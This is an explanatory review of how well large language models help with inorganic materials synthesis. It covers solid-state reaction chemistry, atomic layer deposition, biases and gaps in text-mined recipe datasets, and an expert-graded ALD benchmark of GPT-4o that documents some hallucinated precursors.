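# Large language models as research assistants in materials synthesis: what expert-level knowledge they can and cannot provide

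## What materials synthesis requires and what a language model can be asked for

Materials synthesis means making a solid, film or powder with a chosen composition and structure. Battery cathodes, capacitor ceramics, superconductors and the insulating films inside computer chips depend on it. The material a chemist sets out to make is the target. Precursors are the starting compounds that supply its elements, and a recipe states which precursors to use, how to process them, and at what temperature, for how long and in what gas. Large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text) can write such recipes, and researchers now ask them to.

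Researchers want help with synthesis because it is now the slow step. Software proposes new compounds far faster than laboratories can try them, as van Tilborg, Pasca and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* Theory offers limited help. Organic chemists can often work backwards from a molecule through a chain of well-understood reaction steps, but inorganic synthesis does not break down that way, according to McDermott, McBride and colleagues (2023) in *Assessing Thermodynamic Selectivity of Solid-State Reactions for the Predictive Synthesis*. Inorganic chemists therefore rely on intuition and rules of thumb to choose the precursors, grinding, temperature, atmosphere, time and cooling.

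### From powder to product

In solid-state synthesis a chemist mixes powders and heats them until they react. Barium titanate (BaTiO₃), a ceramic with useful electrical properties, usually starts from barium carbonate and titanium dioxide:

BaCO₃ + TiO₂ → BaTiO₃ + CO₂

Based on the equation, making 10 g of product takes 8.46 g of the carbonate and 3.42 g of the oxide, and releases 1.89 g of carbon dioxide. Solids react only where their grains touch, so the next step is to grind the powders finely and mix them. *The Precursor Genome* (Walters, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) describes how the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, does this. The robot weighs each powder to within 0.2%, adds ethanol and zirconia balls, spins the vial for ten minutes, moves the slurry to a crucible and dries it at 80 °C. The furnace then heats slowly to the chosen temperature, holds it for an hour and cools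 by itself. Ordinary recipes often hold the temperature far longer. The average is 54 hours in published routes to one family of copper-oxide superconductors, according to *A critical reflection on attempts to machine-learn materials synthesis insights* (Sun and David, 2024).

Many recipes have two heating steps. The first, calcination, decomposes precursors such as carbonates and lets atoms diffuse so that the target begins to form. The second, sintering, is hotter and fuses the grains into a dense body. In the recipes used in *Inorganic Synthesis Reaction Condition Prediction with Generative Machine Learning* (2021), sintering was on average 200 °C hotter than calcination.

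The gas in the furnace matters because it controls how much oxygen the metals keep. Air supplies oxygen, argon and vacuum keep it away, and hydrogen removes it. The order of steps can matter as much. Sun and David cite a group that tried to make Sr₂FeMoO₆ by heating strontium, iron and molybdenum precursors together, first in argon, then in dilute hydrogen, then for ten hours at 1,200 °C in argon. The product contained unwanted SrMoO₄. The group then combined strontium and iron first, added the molybdenum oxides afterwards, and obtained the pure compound after two hours at 1,200 °C in nitrogen and hydrogen. Sun and David calculate that forming SrMoO₄ uses 93% of the energy that drives the whole reaction, leaving little for the last step, while combining strontium and iron first uses only 25% before that step.

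SrMoO₄ is a competing phase. A phase here is a solid with its own composition and crystal structure, and a competing phase forms from the same ingredients as the target, in its place. Barium titanate has many competing phases, since chemists have observed at least twelve compounds of barium, titanium and oxygen. When McDermott and colleagues heated the standard precursors for an hour at 1,000 °C, much of the powder had not reacted, and a significant part had become BaTi₂O₅.

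Two grains meet at a contact, and the reaction that releases most energy there tends to run first, whatever the proportions in the crucible as a whole. The new layer then separates the reactants, and atoms must creep through it. Regrinding helps because it exposes fresh contacts. McDermott and colleagues expressed the contest as a number they call primary competition:

C₁ = ΔG(target reaction) − ΔG(most favourable competing reaction)

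Each ΔG is an energy change per atom, and a more negative value means a stronger drive to react. A positive C₁ therefore favours the competing reaction. The calculated C₁ for barium carbonate with titanium dioxide at 600 °C was +0.043 electronvolts (eV) per atom, although calculated energies for carbonates carry a known error. For the unusual pair of barium sulfide and sodium titanate, C₁ was −0.001 eV per atom, and in the experiment this pair produced mainly barium titanate and the expected by-product at 600 to 700 °C. Energies alone cannot predict every outcome, because a favourable reaction may still be too slow to matter.

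### Measuring phase purity

Chemists use X-ray diffraction to find out what the furnace produced. They direct X-rays at the powder and record the scattered intensity at each angle. Rays scattered by regularly spaced planes of atoms reinforce one another only at certain angles, so every crystalline compound has its own set of peaks, and a mixture produces the sets of all its crystalline compounds overlaid.

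Rietveld refinement estimates the amount of each phase from the diffraction peaks. The analyst, or a program, starts from a list of suspected phases and calculates the pattern their mixture would produce. The program then adjusts the amounts, crystal dimensions and peak shapes until the calculated pattern fits the measured one as closely as possible. Phase purity is the target phase's share of the product by weight. In a sample fit that van Tilborg and colleagues published for Li₇La₃Zr₂O₁₂, a lithium conductor for solid-state batteries, the target made up 91.4%, La₂Zr₂O₇ 5.5% and Li₂ZrO₃ 3.1%.

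They put the uncertainty of such figures at 1 to 2%, so a one-point difference between two recipes means little. A larger problem is that a fit can only assign weight to phases that somebody included in the list of candidates. Some structures are also too similar to separate, and in the same experiments the team could not reliably tell the ordered and disordered forms of one of the eight targets apart by diffraction. For these reasons, both van Tilborg's group and the A-Lab team have specialists check the automatic fits.

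### One cycle of atomic layer deposition

Thin films call for other methods. Atomic layer deposition (ALD) grows a film by exposing a surface to two gases in turn. To grow alumina, for instance, an operator can alternate trimethylaluminium, the precursor, with water, the co-reactant. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools*, defines a cycle by four times:

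1. t₁, the precursor dose: the precursor flows in and reacts with the surface.
2. t₂, the first purge: the reactor clears out whatever precursor is left over.
3. t₃, the co-reactant dose: the second gas reacts with the layer that the precursor left.
4. t₄, the second purge: the reactor clears again, ready for the next cycle.

The purges keep the two gases from meeting in the chamber. Each dose is self-limiting because the gas reacts with sites on the surface, and once it has used them all, further exposure adds nothing. The growth per cycle is the thickness that one full cycle adds. At 0.1 nanometres per cycle, a 30-nanometre film takes 300 cycles.

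If a dose is too short, some sites stay empty and growth per cycle falls below its saturated value. A longer dose than necessary produces the same film but wastes precursor and time. Optimizing a process means finding the shortest doses and purges that still give saturated growth. In some real processes, part of the growth never levels off.

### Stability and the convex hull

Researchers usually estimate by computer whether a predicted compound is stable before anyone tries to make it. The calculation starts from formation energy, the energy change per atom when the compound forms from its elements. Researchers plot this energy against composition for every known compound of the same elements and join the lowest points to form a boundary called the convex hull. A compound above the hull can release energy by splitting into others, while a compound on it cannot. The compound's height above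 this boundary is called its energy above the hull. For example, if a compound has a formation energy of −0.95 eV per atom and a mixture of its stable neighbours with the same overall composition has −1.00 eV per atom, the compound lies 0.05 eV, or 50 millielectronvolts (meV), per atom above the hull.

A compound's energy above the convex hull helps indicate whether chemists can make it. Nearly all observed bulk inorganic solids lie on the hull or within about 100 meV per atom of it, according to *Generative Models for Crystalline Materials* (2025). *AI-enhanced discovery and accelerated synthesis of metal phosphosulfides* (2026) reports that chemists have made only 3% of the metal phosphosulfides between 50 and 100 meV above the hull.

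A compound's place on the hull describes where its atoms would settle given unlimited time, but doesn't specify precursors, temperatures or durations. SrMoO₄ and BaTi₂O₅ show how a reaction can stall before reaching that arrangement. Sun and David cite an attempt to make 24 new sulfides and selenides. Calculations had placed 14 of them on the hull, but none of the predicted compounds formed.

### Tamman's rule

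Chemists have long relied on Tamman's rule (also spelled Tammann's) to choose a firing temperature. The rule ties the start of a reaction to the melting points of the precursors, on the reasoning that heat creates defects through which atoms can move, and that these defects multiply sharply well below melting. Versions of the rule differ widely. Sun and David give it as firing above a third to a half of the precursor melting points, while McDermott and colleagues place the onset at two-thirds of the lowest one, measured in kelvin. Lithium carbonate melts at 720 °C, or 993 kelvin. Two-thirds of that is 389 °C, a half is 223 °C and a third is 58 °C.

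*Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (Walters, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) reported the first large test of the two-thirds version of the rule. The A-Lab held 1,035 pairs of common precursors for one hour at the temperature the rule prescribes. Of the 1,000 pairs that gave usable results, only 25.3% formed a compound containing material from both precursors. Another 36.7% showed no change, and in the rest a precursor changed on its own, for example by decomposing. The test probably missed some slow reactions because the hold was so short. For 26 reactions whose starting temperatures other experiments had measured directly, the rule was wrong by 131 °C on average. It was almost exact for lithium carbonate with the iron oxide Fe₃O₄, which begin to react at 390 °C, but it gives 439 °C for sodium carbonate with molybdenum oxide, which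 begin to react at 200 °C.

Tamman's rule also concerns only the beginning of a reaction, so it is best used as a starting point for finding a firing temperature. One of van Tilborg and colleagues' recipes for Li₇La₃Zr₂O₁₂ uses lithium carbonate and fires at 1,100 °C, about 700 degrees above the temperature the rule gives.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After the words "calcine the mixture at", 900, 1,000 and 1,100 might all have a fair chance of coming next. Yanguas-Gil notes that the same question can produce different answers because the software usually samples from these probabilities. Anyone testing a model therefore has to ask more than once. The process does not compare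 the chosen number with an experiment, and a fluent sentence can describe a reaction nobody has reported, an error known as a hallucination.

Many current models first generate a chain of intermediate reasoning, which helps with problems that take several steps. Researchers can add to a model in other ways:

- Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of one task, such as pairs of targets and precursors. This changes the model itself.
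- Retrieval finds relevant documents and places them in the prompt. The model stays the same but has more to work from.
- An agent connects a model to software that lets it call tools, read the results and decide the next step.

Yanguas-Gil describes an agent that runs an ALD reactor. The model writes a structured instruction specifying gas channels and a number of cycles, and conventional software translates it into equipment commands. In this type of agent, the results can return to the model in a new prompt, and the loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or reaches a set limit.

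### Four kinds of request

Researchers ask models for help of very different kinds, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

The simplest request is to recall a published fact that a specialist could look up, such as which gases grow alumina or when barium peroxide decomposes. A model also needs such recall when it is asked to "grow ten cycles of alumina" in the ALD reactor, because it has to know which gases to use. If the request is "grow ten cycles of TMA/water", where TMA is trimethylaluminium, the gases are already named and the model only has to translate the request into commands.

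A researcher may instead want a model to reproduce a known recipe, meaning the precursors and temperatures for a target that already has a published route. *Language Models Enable Data-Augmented Synthesis Planning for Inorganic Materials* (Prein, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this without fine-tuning, giving each model 40 example recipes in the prompt. A set of precursors counted as correct only if it exactly matched the published one. This could understate the models' ability, since other precursors might work too, or overstate it, since the published recipes may have been in the training data.

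A model judging recipes for a new target has no published synthesis of it to draw on. Van Tilborg and colleagues showed a model two recipes for the same compound and asked which would give the higher phase purity. In their sample prompt, for the well-known Li₇La₃Zr₂O₁₂, one recipe calls for firing at 1,100 °C in air for eight hours and the other at 550 °C in vacuum for four hours. They also asked the same question about three compounds with no published synthesis, for which only an experiment could show which recipe was better.

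A chemist can ask a model to diagnose why a particular experiment failed. If BaTi₂O₅ turns up in the barium titanate, the cause might be poor mixing, too little time, the wrong temperature or the choice of precursor, and each needs a different remedy. The prompt therefore has to include what the chemist did and what the diffraction pattern showed, including details that are seldom recorded in a written procedure. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) includes this kind of request in its experiments. A chemist and a model each write a plan for the same target, the laboratory tries each plan twice, and both revise their plans after a failure.

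## What the published record of syntheses contains and leaves out

A language model learns about synthesis mainly from what chemists have written. Sun and David examined that record through two collections of recipes that Sun helped to build at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory between 2016 and 2019. One holds 31,782 recipes for solid-state synthesis, and the other holds 35,675 for synthesis from solution, in which the solid forms in a liquid. *Text-mined dataset of inorganic materials synthesis recipes* (Kononova, Huo and colleagues, 2019) presented the first version of the solid-state collection, and researchers have since trained several recipe-prediction programs on it. Sun and David concluded that such programs capture how chemists have worked but offer little new guidance on how to make a new material.

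### From papers to recipes

The Berkeley group downloaded 4.2 million papers with the publishers' permission. They took only papers published after 2000, because most older ones are scanned pages that software reads badly. A classifier then searched 6.2 million paragraphs from the experimental sections and found 53,538 that described solid-state synthesis.

The next step was to identify each compound's role, which depends on context. Zirconium dioxide, for example, is a precursor in one paper and the grinding medium in another. The group therefore replaced every chemical name with the same placeholder and trained a neural network to infer each compound's role from the surrounding words, using 834 paragraphs that they had labelled by hand. Other software recognized "calcined", "fired" and "baked" as the same operation and linked each operation to its temperature, time and gas. A final program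 tried to balance a chemical equation from the precursors to the target.

The software produced a balanced equation for only 28% of the solid-state paragraphs, partly because some paragraphs lacked the necessary information. When the group checked 100 random paragraphs, 30 did not give a complete set of starting materials and products, so even an expert could not have reconstructed the reaction. The collection later grew to its final size of 95,283 paragraphs.

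The recipes that made it into the collection also have gaps. Sun and David report an accuracy score of 93% for the chemical compositions alone, but only 51% for all the attributes of a recipe together. *Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery* (2025), which presents a newer dataset, reports that more than 92% of the records in the original solid-state collection are missing something essential, such as the heating temperature, the duration or the mixing medium. That figure includes both details that authors left out and details that the software missed.

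### Many recipes for the same materials

The 31,782 solid-state recipes cover only 4,855 chemical systems (sets of elements, such as strontium, iron, molybdenum and oxygen). The 42 most common systems account for a fifth of these recipes. In the solution collection, two systems account for a fifth. Prein and colleagues started from a version of the solid-state collection with 33,343 recipes and removed entries with ambiguous or inconsistent formulas. This left 18,804 reactions, of which 9,255 were unique.

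Oxides make up 91.5% of the solid-state recipes. The collection has recipes for 58% of the 785 known systems that contain an oxide of two metals, compared with 13% (72 of 532) for sulfides of two metals and 6% (19 of 296) for nitrides. The shortage of sulfide recipes is unfortunate because sulfides matter for solid-state batteries and solar cells, and because calculated stability is a poor guide to which sulfides will form.

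The recipes for the missing sulfides probably exist. In a conference discussion published as *Discovering synthesis targets* (Anker, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues, 2024), Sun said that many of them appeared before 2000 and so fell outside the search. He added that lessons from oxides apply poorly to sulfides. He guesses that this is because hot oxides usually lose oxygen as a gas, while sulfides often form liquid sulfur, which changes how the solids react.

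The solid-state collection contains no exchange reactions, in which two compounds swap metals. These reactions work well when ordinary oxide precursors have little energy to release. For example, reacting lithium cobalt oxide with platinum chloride is a reliable way to grow crystals of PtCoO₂, an oxide that conducts electricity better than platinum. Platinum replaces the lithium in the oxide, and water washes out the lithium chloride byproduct.

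### YBCO and the popular precursor

YBCO (YBa₂Cu₃O₇₋ₓ) is a ceramic that superconducts above the boiling point of liquid nitrogen, and laboratories have made it many thousands of times. In the usual recipe, a chemist grinds yttrium oxide, barium carbonate (BaCO₃) and copper oxide together and bakes them at about 950 °C for more than 12 hours. The reaction is often still incomplete, so the chemist has to regrind the pellets and bake them again.

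Sun and David found 237 recipes for YBCO and related compounds, and 80% of them used barium carbonate. Miura, Bartel and colleagues (2020) counted it in 176 of 237 recipes (74%) in *Observing and modeling the sequential pairwise reactions that drive solid-state ceramic synthesis*. Barium peroxide (BaO₂) appeared in eight.

The peroxide mixture reacts much faster than the carbonate mixture. Miura and colleagues heated both at 30 °C per minute and recorded diffraction patterns as the temperature rose. The carbonate mixture was still mostly unreacted at 940 °C, while the peroxide mixture had become YBCO in 30 minutes (Sun and David say 25), about as long as the heating took.

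The difference comes from a liquid that forms when barium peroxide is used. Barium peroxide and copper oxide react early, at around 500 °C, and their products melt at about 890 °C. The melt carries barium and copper quickly into the grains of yttrium oxide. Barium carbonate breaks down too slowly to start this sequence. Miura and colleagues rule out the peroxide route's larger overall energy release as the cause. The reaction between the barium and copper compounds uses up about two-thirds of that energy before yttrium takes part, and what remains is similar to the total for the carbonate route.

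Chemists have a practical reason to avoid the peroxide. It is not very stable in air, and chemists told Sun and David that about 5% turns into carbonate over time, so a weighed portion no longer contains the expected amount of barium. For their Precursor Genome dataset, Walters and colleagues left an open sample of each precursor in laboratory air for 48 hours. The peroxide gained 0.46% in weight, while the carbonate gained 0.02%. If carbonate formation caused all of the peroxide's gain, roughly 3% of it had converted.

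Still, avoiding a day of baking and regrinding seems worth the trouble of using a fresh bottle and storing it carefully. A one-page article in a chemistry teaching journal recommended the peroxide in 2001 and reported that it cut a student exercise from 12 hours to four. Sun and David also learned privately that a group at Princeton has long used barium nitrate for superconductors of this family. Most chemists went on copying the published carbonate recipe, and a program that learns from how often precursors appear will recommend the carbonate too.

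### The order of reactions in Sr₂FeMoO₆

Sun was searching for odd recipes when he found the two-stage route to Sr₂FeMoO₆, in which strontium and iron react before molybdenum is present. He reasoned that a recipe with common precursors and round numbers, such as 12 hours at 900 °C, probably worked almost at once, while unusual precursors or a setting like 835 °C for 3.75 hours suggested that the chemist had struggled. Experimentalists had told him that a publishable recipe often takes 10 to 30 attempts.

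Most recipes for oxides of three metals start from the three simple oxides. Some, however, start from an oxide that already contains two of the metals, and Sun went back to the original papers to find out why. For Sr₂FeMoO₆, calculated reaction energies show why SrMoO₄ gets in the way:

SrO + MoO₃ → SrMoO₄, ΔH = −212 kJ per mole of strontium

2 SrO + ½ Fe₂O₃ + ¼ O₂ → Sr₂FeO₄₋δ, ΔH = −53 kJ per mole of strontium

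Three different grains can meet only at a point, so reactions start between pairs. Strontium reacts with molybdenum first because that reaction releases four times as much heat as the one with iron. Only 16 kJ per mole of strontium then remains to turn SrMoO₄ and iron oxide into the target. If the chemist combines strontium and iron first, that step releases 53 kJ of a total of about 228 kJ and leaves about 175 kJ for the final reaction.

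Sun and David found about 20 more recipes in the collection that fit the same pattern. Sun and other colleagues then made 35 known oxides by both methods in a robotic laboratory, and the route through a high-energy intermediate often gave the better result. Some of the most effective intermediates, including LiPO₃ and LiBO₂, do not appear in the text-mined recipes. The underlying rule, that the pair of reactants with the most energy to release reacts first, is less reliable for sulfides and for compounds made only of metals.

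Sun and David consider the anomalous recipes the most interesting part of the dataset. A statistical model fits the common cases, and the anomalous recipes are too few to change it. They were useful because a chemist noticed them, read the papers and looked for a physical cause.

### Missing failures

If a recipe takes 10 to 30 attempts, a paper usually reports only the last one. Chemists tend to stop once the recipe works, because they made the material to study its properties. The failed attempts stay in notebooks, although they would show under which conditions the recipe fails. For example, if every published synthesis of a compound used 600 °C or more, a reader cannot tell whether 500 °C would have been enough.

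The A-Lab's experiments with pairs of precursors give an idea of what a complete record looks like. Walters and colleagues report that 69.3% of the reactions were favourable according to calculations, but only 14.3% of the usable experiments ran to completion. That success rate is not typical, because the heating was brief and the robot did not try to improve on the first result. But the dataset includes every outcome, the measured furnace temperatures and the weight of powder recovered, which almost no journal article provides.

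In the discussion that Anker and colleagues recorded, Sun asked for reports of serious attempts that failed under a wide range of conditions, and for an account of the pitfalls wherever a successful synthesis turned out to be complicated. He does not want chemists to publish every failure, because the useful ones would be hard to find among so many.

### Details that authors leave out

Even a successful recipe can omit something that decided the outcome. Chemists told Sun and David that oxynitrides (compounds containing both oxygen and nitrogen) can be easier to make in winter than in summer, that calcium carbonate can take a different crystal form in a metal container than in a plastic one, and that how a person moves the pestle can affect a battery material's performance. These anecdotes from private conversations are typical of tacit knowledge, which practitioners pick up at the bench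 and seldom write down. Humidity may explain the seasonal difference, but papers rarely report it.

Cruse, Baibakova and colleagues (2023), in *Text Mining the Literature to Inform Experiments and Rationalize Impurity Phase Formation*, checked 177 papers on thin films of bismuth ferrite (BiFeO₃) for missing synthesis details. Bismuth ferrite is both magnetic and electrically polarized, and chemists make these films by dissolving bismuth and iron salts, spinning the solution onto a surface and heating it. The ratio of bismuth to iron was missing from 21% of the papers, the concentration of the solution from 31%, the stirring time from 39% and the stirring temperature from 47%.

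They then tried to repeat four published recipes, filling the gaps with typical values from other papers. Two worked on the first attempt. The third produced a pure film on both attempts, although the original paper reported an impurity. The fourth did not give the bismuth-to-iron ratio. At a ratio of 0.9 the film did not crystallize, at 1.0 it contained bismuth oxide, and at 1.05 it was pure. Bismuth evaporates during heating, so experienced chemists add a little extra. A newcomer who followed the formula BiFeO₃ would choose 1.0 and get an impure film.

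Four recipes are too few to estimate how often published syntheses can be repeated. They do show that a reader can sometimes recover a missing value by comparing many papers, a task that suits a language model. The comparison only works if enough other authors reported the value.

### Habits that look like chemistry

Published heating times also reflect chemists' working hours. Sun gave the example of a reaction that finishes in 21 minutes. A chemist puts the sample in the furnace in the evening, takes it out the next morning and reports 12 hours. Others report six or 24 hours. A program trained on these papers learns times set by chemists' schedules and cannot recover the 21 minutes from the text. Temperatures have a similar problem. In programs trained on the recipes, the precursors' melting points predicted the firing temperature, in line with Tammann's rule, but chemists may have chosen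 those temperatures because they knew the rule.

In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) tested experimentally whether popular choices are better choices. They studied metal oxides that crystallize around amines (nitrogen-containing organic molecules) in hot, pressurized water. A database of 5,010 such crystal structures contained 415 amines, but 70 of those amines accounted for 79% of the structures.

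The team bought 55 amines at similar prices, 27 of them popular and 28 rarely or never used. They ran about ten experiments with each, 548 in all, choosing the pH and the amount of amine at random within sensible limits. Good crystals formed at least once with 17 of the popular amines (63%) and 21 of the others (75%). The difference could be chance, so the experiments provide no evidence that the popular amines work better. The laboratory's notebooks showed a similar habit. Over three years, students had run almost every experiment at pH 8, the value in the first published report. The random experiments succeeded across a wide pH range, and more often at higher pH.

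Jia and colleagues then trained one set of programs on 467 experiments that people had chosen and another on 370 random ones. Both sets included failures. On 110 new experiments, the best program trained on human choices predicted the outcome correctly 69% of the time, and the best one trained on random choices 79%. The first figure is only six percentage points better than always predicting failure, since 69 of the 110 experiments failed. The test experiments were also random, which somewhat favours the programs trained on random data. For two amines where each program proposed its own experiments, the one trained on human choices did slightly better, with 16 successes in 20 against 12. For six other amines it made no distinctive suggestions, while the program trained on random data led to at least one success with each.

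Jia and colleagues' study covers one area of chemistry, and nobody has run the same test on furnace recipes at that scale. In *Rolling the dice again*, a later comment on their work in the study, Schrier and Norquist describe chemists as "creatures of habit" who return to the same reagents and narrow range of conditions. The YBCO example suggests that solid-state chemists do much the same.

### A dataset that records impurities

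Text-mined collections long left out how well a synthesis had worked. To address this, Lee, Cruse and colleagues (2025), in *Text-mined dataset of solid-state syntheses with impurity phases using Large Language Model*, used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to extract the precursors, the target and any impurity from each paper's abstract, synthesis paragraphs, results and discussion. Their dataset contains 80,806 solid-state syntheses, 18,869 of them with an impurity.

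In 83 reactions that people had annotated, GPT-4o found 97% of the precursors and 90% of the impurities, although there were only 21 impurities. It found just 69% of the targets. A newer model would probably miss fewer, but it could not extract information that the papers don't contain.

With outcomes attached, the dataset shows how often chemists report a clean product from the same starting materials:

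| Target | Precursors | Syntheses | No impurity reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaTiO₃ | BaCO₃, TiO₂ | 302 | 258 (85%) |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Y₂O₃, BaCO₃, CuO | 138 | 91 (66%) |
| BiFeO₃ | Bi₂O₃, Fe₂O₃ | 221 | 107 (48%) |
| Ti₃SiC₂ | Ti, Si, C | 71 | 26 (37%) |

Lee and colleagues take mixed results like those for BiFeO₃ as a sign that unrecorded variables affect the outcome. This is plausible, but the table groups syntheses by their ingredients alone, so ordinary differences in temperature and time must explain part of the spread. The figures probably also overstate how often the recipes give a pure product, because a synthesis counts as pure if the paper mentions no impurity, even if nobody looked hard for one.

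The dataset can also show that one set of precursors works better than another. Chemists who made the carbide Ti₃AlC₂ from titanium, aluminium and carbon reported a pure product in 52 of 91 cases. Those who started from two ready-made carbides, Ti₂AlC and TiC, reported one in 32 of 34. Calculated stability would be a poor substitute for such records. Lee and colleagues looked up the energies for 3,267 reactions that left an impurity, and the impurity was closer to the convex hull than the target in only about 31% of them. In more than half of the reactions, both compounds lay on the hull.

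The dataset adds partial failures to the record, but reactions that produced none of the target are still rare in it because chemists seldom publish them. The literature search again started with papers from 2000.

### How far the gaps carry over to language models

General language models can learn from textbooks, theses, review articles and whole papers as well as extracted recipes, so some of the gaps that Sun and David found may not affect them. Their training text may include work on sulfides from before 2000, the passage in which the Sr₂FeMoO₆ chemists explained their extra step, or the 2001 teaching article on YBCO, which the text-mined collection lacks. Outsiders usually cannot check whether it does, because developers rarely publish a full list of their training text.

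Reading more widely recovers only some of what journal articles omit. A thesis has room for some of the failed attempts, and a textbook may explain that bismuth evaporates. But the humidity on the day of a successful synthesis, or the 29 attempts before it, may exist only in a notebook or in someone's memory.

The effect of habit is harder to judge. A model trained to predict likely text is likely to continue a YBCO recipe with barium carbonate. Its training data may also include Miura and colleagues' explanation of why the peroxide is faster, which it could use if a chemist asks for the quickest route. YBCO is a poor test of whether a model can reason beyond the usual choice of precursor, because the answer has been in print for years. A fairer test would use a material whose better precursor nobody has published.

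In 2024, Sun and David doubted that language models would discover such things on their own. They argued that a program that predicts the next word has no representation of grains touching in a powder and no access to the energies of competing reactions. The second objection is now weaker, since an agent can look up or calculate these energies. They also expected language models to make extraction faster without making the literature more varied, and Lee and colleagues' dataset largely supports this.

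Language models could nevertheless make odd recipes easier to find. Sun had to classify recipes by their precursors and then read the papers himself, because no search engine has a category for unusual syntheses. GPT-4o correctly interpreted some passages in which authors said they had added a step to prevent a particular impurity. The earlier software skipped such explanations, but a model could search for them in every paper it is allowed to access.

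## How well models answer specialists' questions

The most direct way to test whether the gaps in the published record carry over into a model's answers is to have specialists question it about their own field and grade what it writes. This takes a lot of expert time, so most tests of materials knowledge use exam questions with an answer key. Only a few groups have had experts read full answers, and the study closest to synthesis is about atomic layer deposition (ALD).

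### Seventy questions about atomic layer deposition

*Benchmarking large language models for materials synthesis* (Yanguas-Gil, Dearing and colleagues, 2024) introduced ALDbench, a set of 70 questions about atomic layer deposition (ALD). Six ALD specialists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote questions that a researcher new to a process might ask an AI assistant. Of the 70, 22 are about how to grow or etch a material, 16 about details of a particular process, 27 about ALD in general and five about applications. They include "Who invented ALD?" and a question about the growth per cycle of magnesium oxide from a named precursor and water at 200 °C.

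The specialists rated the difficulty and specificity of every question on a scale from 1 to 5. A 5 for difficulty meant that only a top expert could answer, and a 5 for specificity meant that the answer had to be precise and quantitative. The average was 2.7 for difficulty and 3.0 for specificity. The two ratings were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.12), because an easy question can still require one exact number. The specialists often disagreed about difficulty, even though their field is narrow.

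The team asked GPT-4o the questions without giving it access to a search engine or telling it to act as an expert. They asked each question in a separate session so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. They had also tried the older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but according to Yanguas-Gil's 2026 review, only GPT-4o's answers were good enough to merit a dedicated study.

Seven specialists then graded the answers independently. Each could choose which ones to review, and together they produced 236 reviews, or 3.4 per question:

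| Criterion | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 5 | Average score | Questions with at least one score of 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | Very low | Excellent | 3.7 | 25 (36%) |
| Specificity | Too broad | Targeted | 3.6 | 29 (41%) |
| Relevance | Irrelevant | Relevant | 3.7 | 28 (40%) |
| Accuracy | All made up | All correct | 3.9 | 18 (26%) |

The 36% figure overstates the graders' dissatisfaction. Only 34 of the 236 reviews gave a low quality score, and these were spread over 25 questions, so at least 16 of those questions had just one dissatisfied grader. The graders also differed in severity, with their individual average quality scores ranging from 3.2 to 4.1.

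Accuracy had the highest average score, and many answers scored higher on accuracy than on overall quality. A correct answer could still disappoint a specialist who wanted the usual process for a material but got a broad survey.

A score of 3.7 is hard to judge because no human specialist answered the same questions for comparison. Most of the graders had also helped write the questions. The team collected only one answer to each question, so the scores do not show how much GPT-4o's answers vary between attempts.

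### Processes nobody has reported

Answers about how to grow a material are the easiest to check against the literature. In these answers, Yanguas-Gil and colleagues found several processes that, as far as they could tell, nobody had ever reported. They counted at least five suspected hallucinations in all, but they examined only some of the answers this closely.

Growing magnesium fluoride (MgF₂) by atomic layer deposition (ALD) requires a gas that supplies fluorine. When specialists asked GPT-4o for a good way to grow it, the model correctly suggested titanium tetrafluoride and a complex of hydrogen fluoride with pyridine. It also suggested nitrogen trifluoride (NF₃) and sulfur hexafluoride (SF₆), but the specialists could find no precedent for either in magnesium fluoride ALD.

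The extra gases, SF₆ and NF₃, do appear in real papers on atomic layer deposition (ALD). Researchers have used SF₆ plasmas to grow aluminium and lithium fluorides by ALD, and NF₃ to etch films grown by ALD. GPT-4o seems to have turned this association into a recipe, but it left out the plasma. SF₆ is very stable and needs a plasma to break it into reactive fragments, so a student who used it in an ordinary heated reactor would probably grow nothing.

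The answer about cobalt oxide (Co₃O₄) had a similar fault. GPT-4o listed cobalt(II) nitrate among the precursors, but again the specialists knew of no ALD process that uses it. An ALD precursor has to evaporate without decomposing, and the common form of cobalt nitrate decomposes when heated. Chemists often use cobalt nitrate to make cobalt oxide from solution, which may be where the error came from.

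A process with no published precedent may still be possible, but the magnesium fluoride question was about finding a good one, and the answer listed untested options alongside established ones with equal confidence. Only someone who already knew the field or looked up each gas could tell them apart.

Other faults were less serious. For zinc oxide from diethylzinc and water, one of the most studied ALD processes, GPT-4o gave ranges for the growth per cycle and some temperatures where a specialist would expect specific values. The ranges were correct but too broad to help someone set up a reactor or check whether it was working properly.

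GPT-4o also tended to list precursors and co-reactants separately, as if any precursor would work with any co-reactant. Water and ozone can often replace each other in growing oxides, but that isn't true of co-reactants in general. Even when both work, the growth per cycle can differ, as it does with trimethylaluminium. These separate lists appeared in almost every answer that described a process, so they were much more common than the invented chemistry.

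GPT-4o also had some trouble with chemical names. It failed to recognize a molybdenum compound as an alkylamide, although the question included the full name, which identifies it as one. It did well on the principles of atomic layer deposition, explaining self-limiting reactions clearly but making a few mistakes when it had to reason about their consequences.

### Specific questions and accuracy

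GPT-4o's vague numbers suggest that it was less reliable when a question demanded a precise answer. To test this, Yanguas-Gil and colleagues split the review scores into two groups, 4 or 5 and 3 or less, and split the question ratings the same way. They then used Fisher's exact test to calculate the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

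The counts they published contain errors. As printed, only 67 of 235 reviews gave accuracy a 4 or 5. Even if all 67 had given a 5 and all the others a 3, the average would be 3.57, well below the reported 3.9. The labels for high and low scores therefore appear to be reversed, and the same kind of check suggests that the labels for the questions are reversed as well. One count is also misprinted as 132, where the totals imply 102. With these corrections, the counts agree with the conclusions that the team drew in its text:

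| Answers scoring 4 or 5 for | Questions rated 1–3 | Questions rated 4–5 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, by difficulty | 102 of 162 (63%) | 35 of 73 (48%) | 0.033 |
| Specificity, by difficulty | 82 of 162 (51%) | 35 of 73 (48%) | 0.778 |
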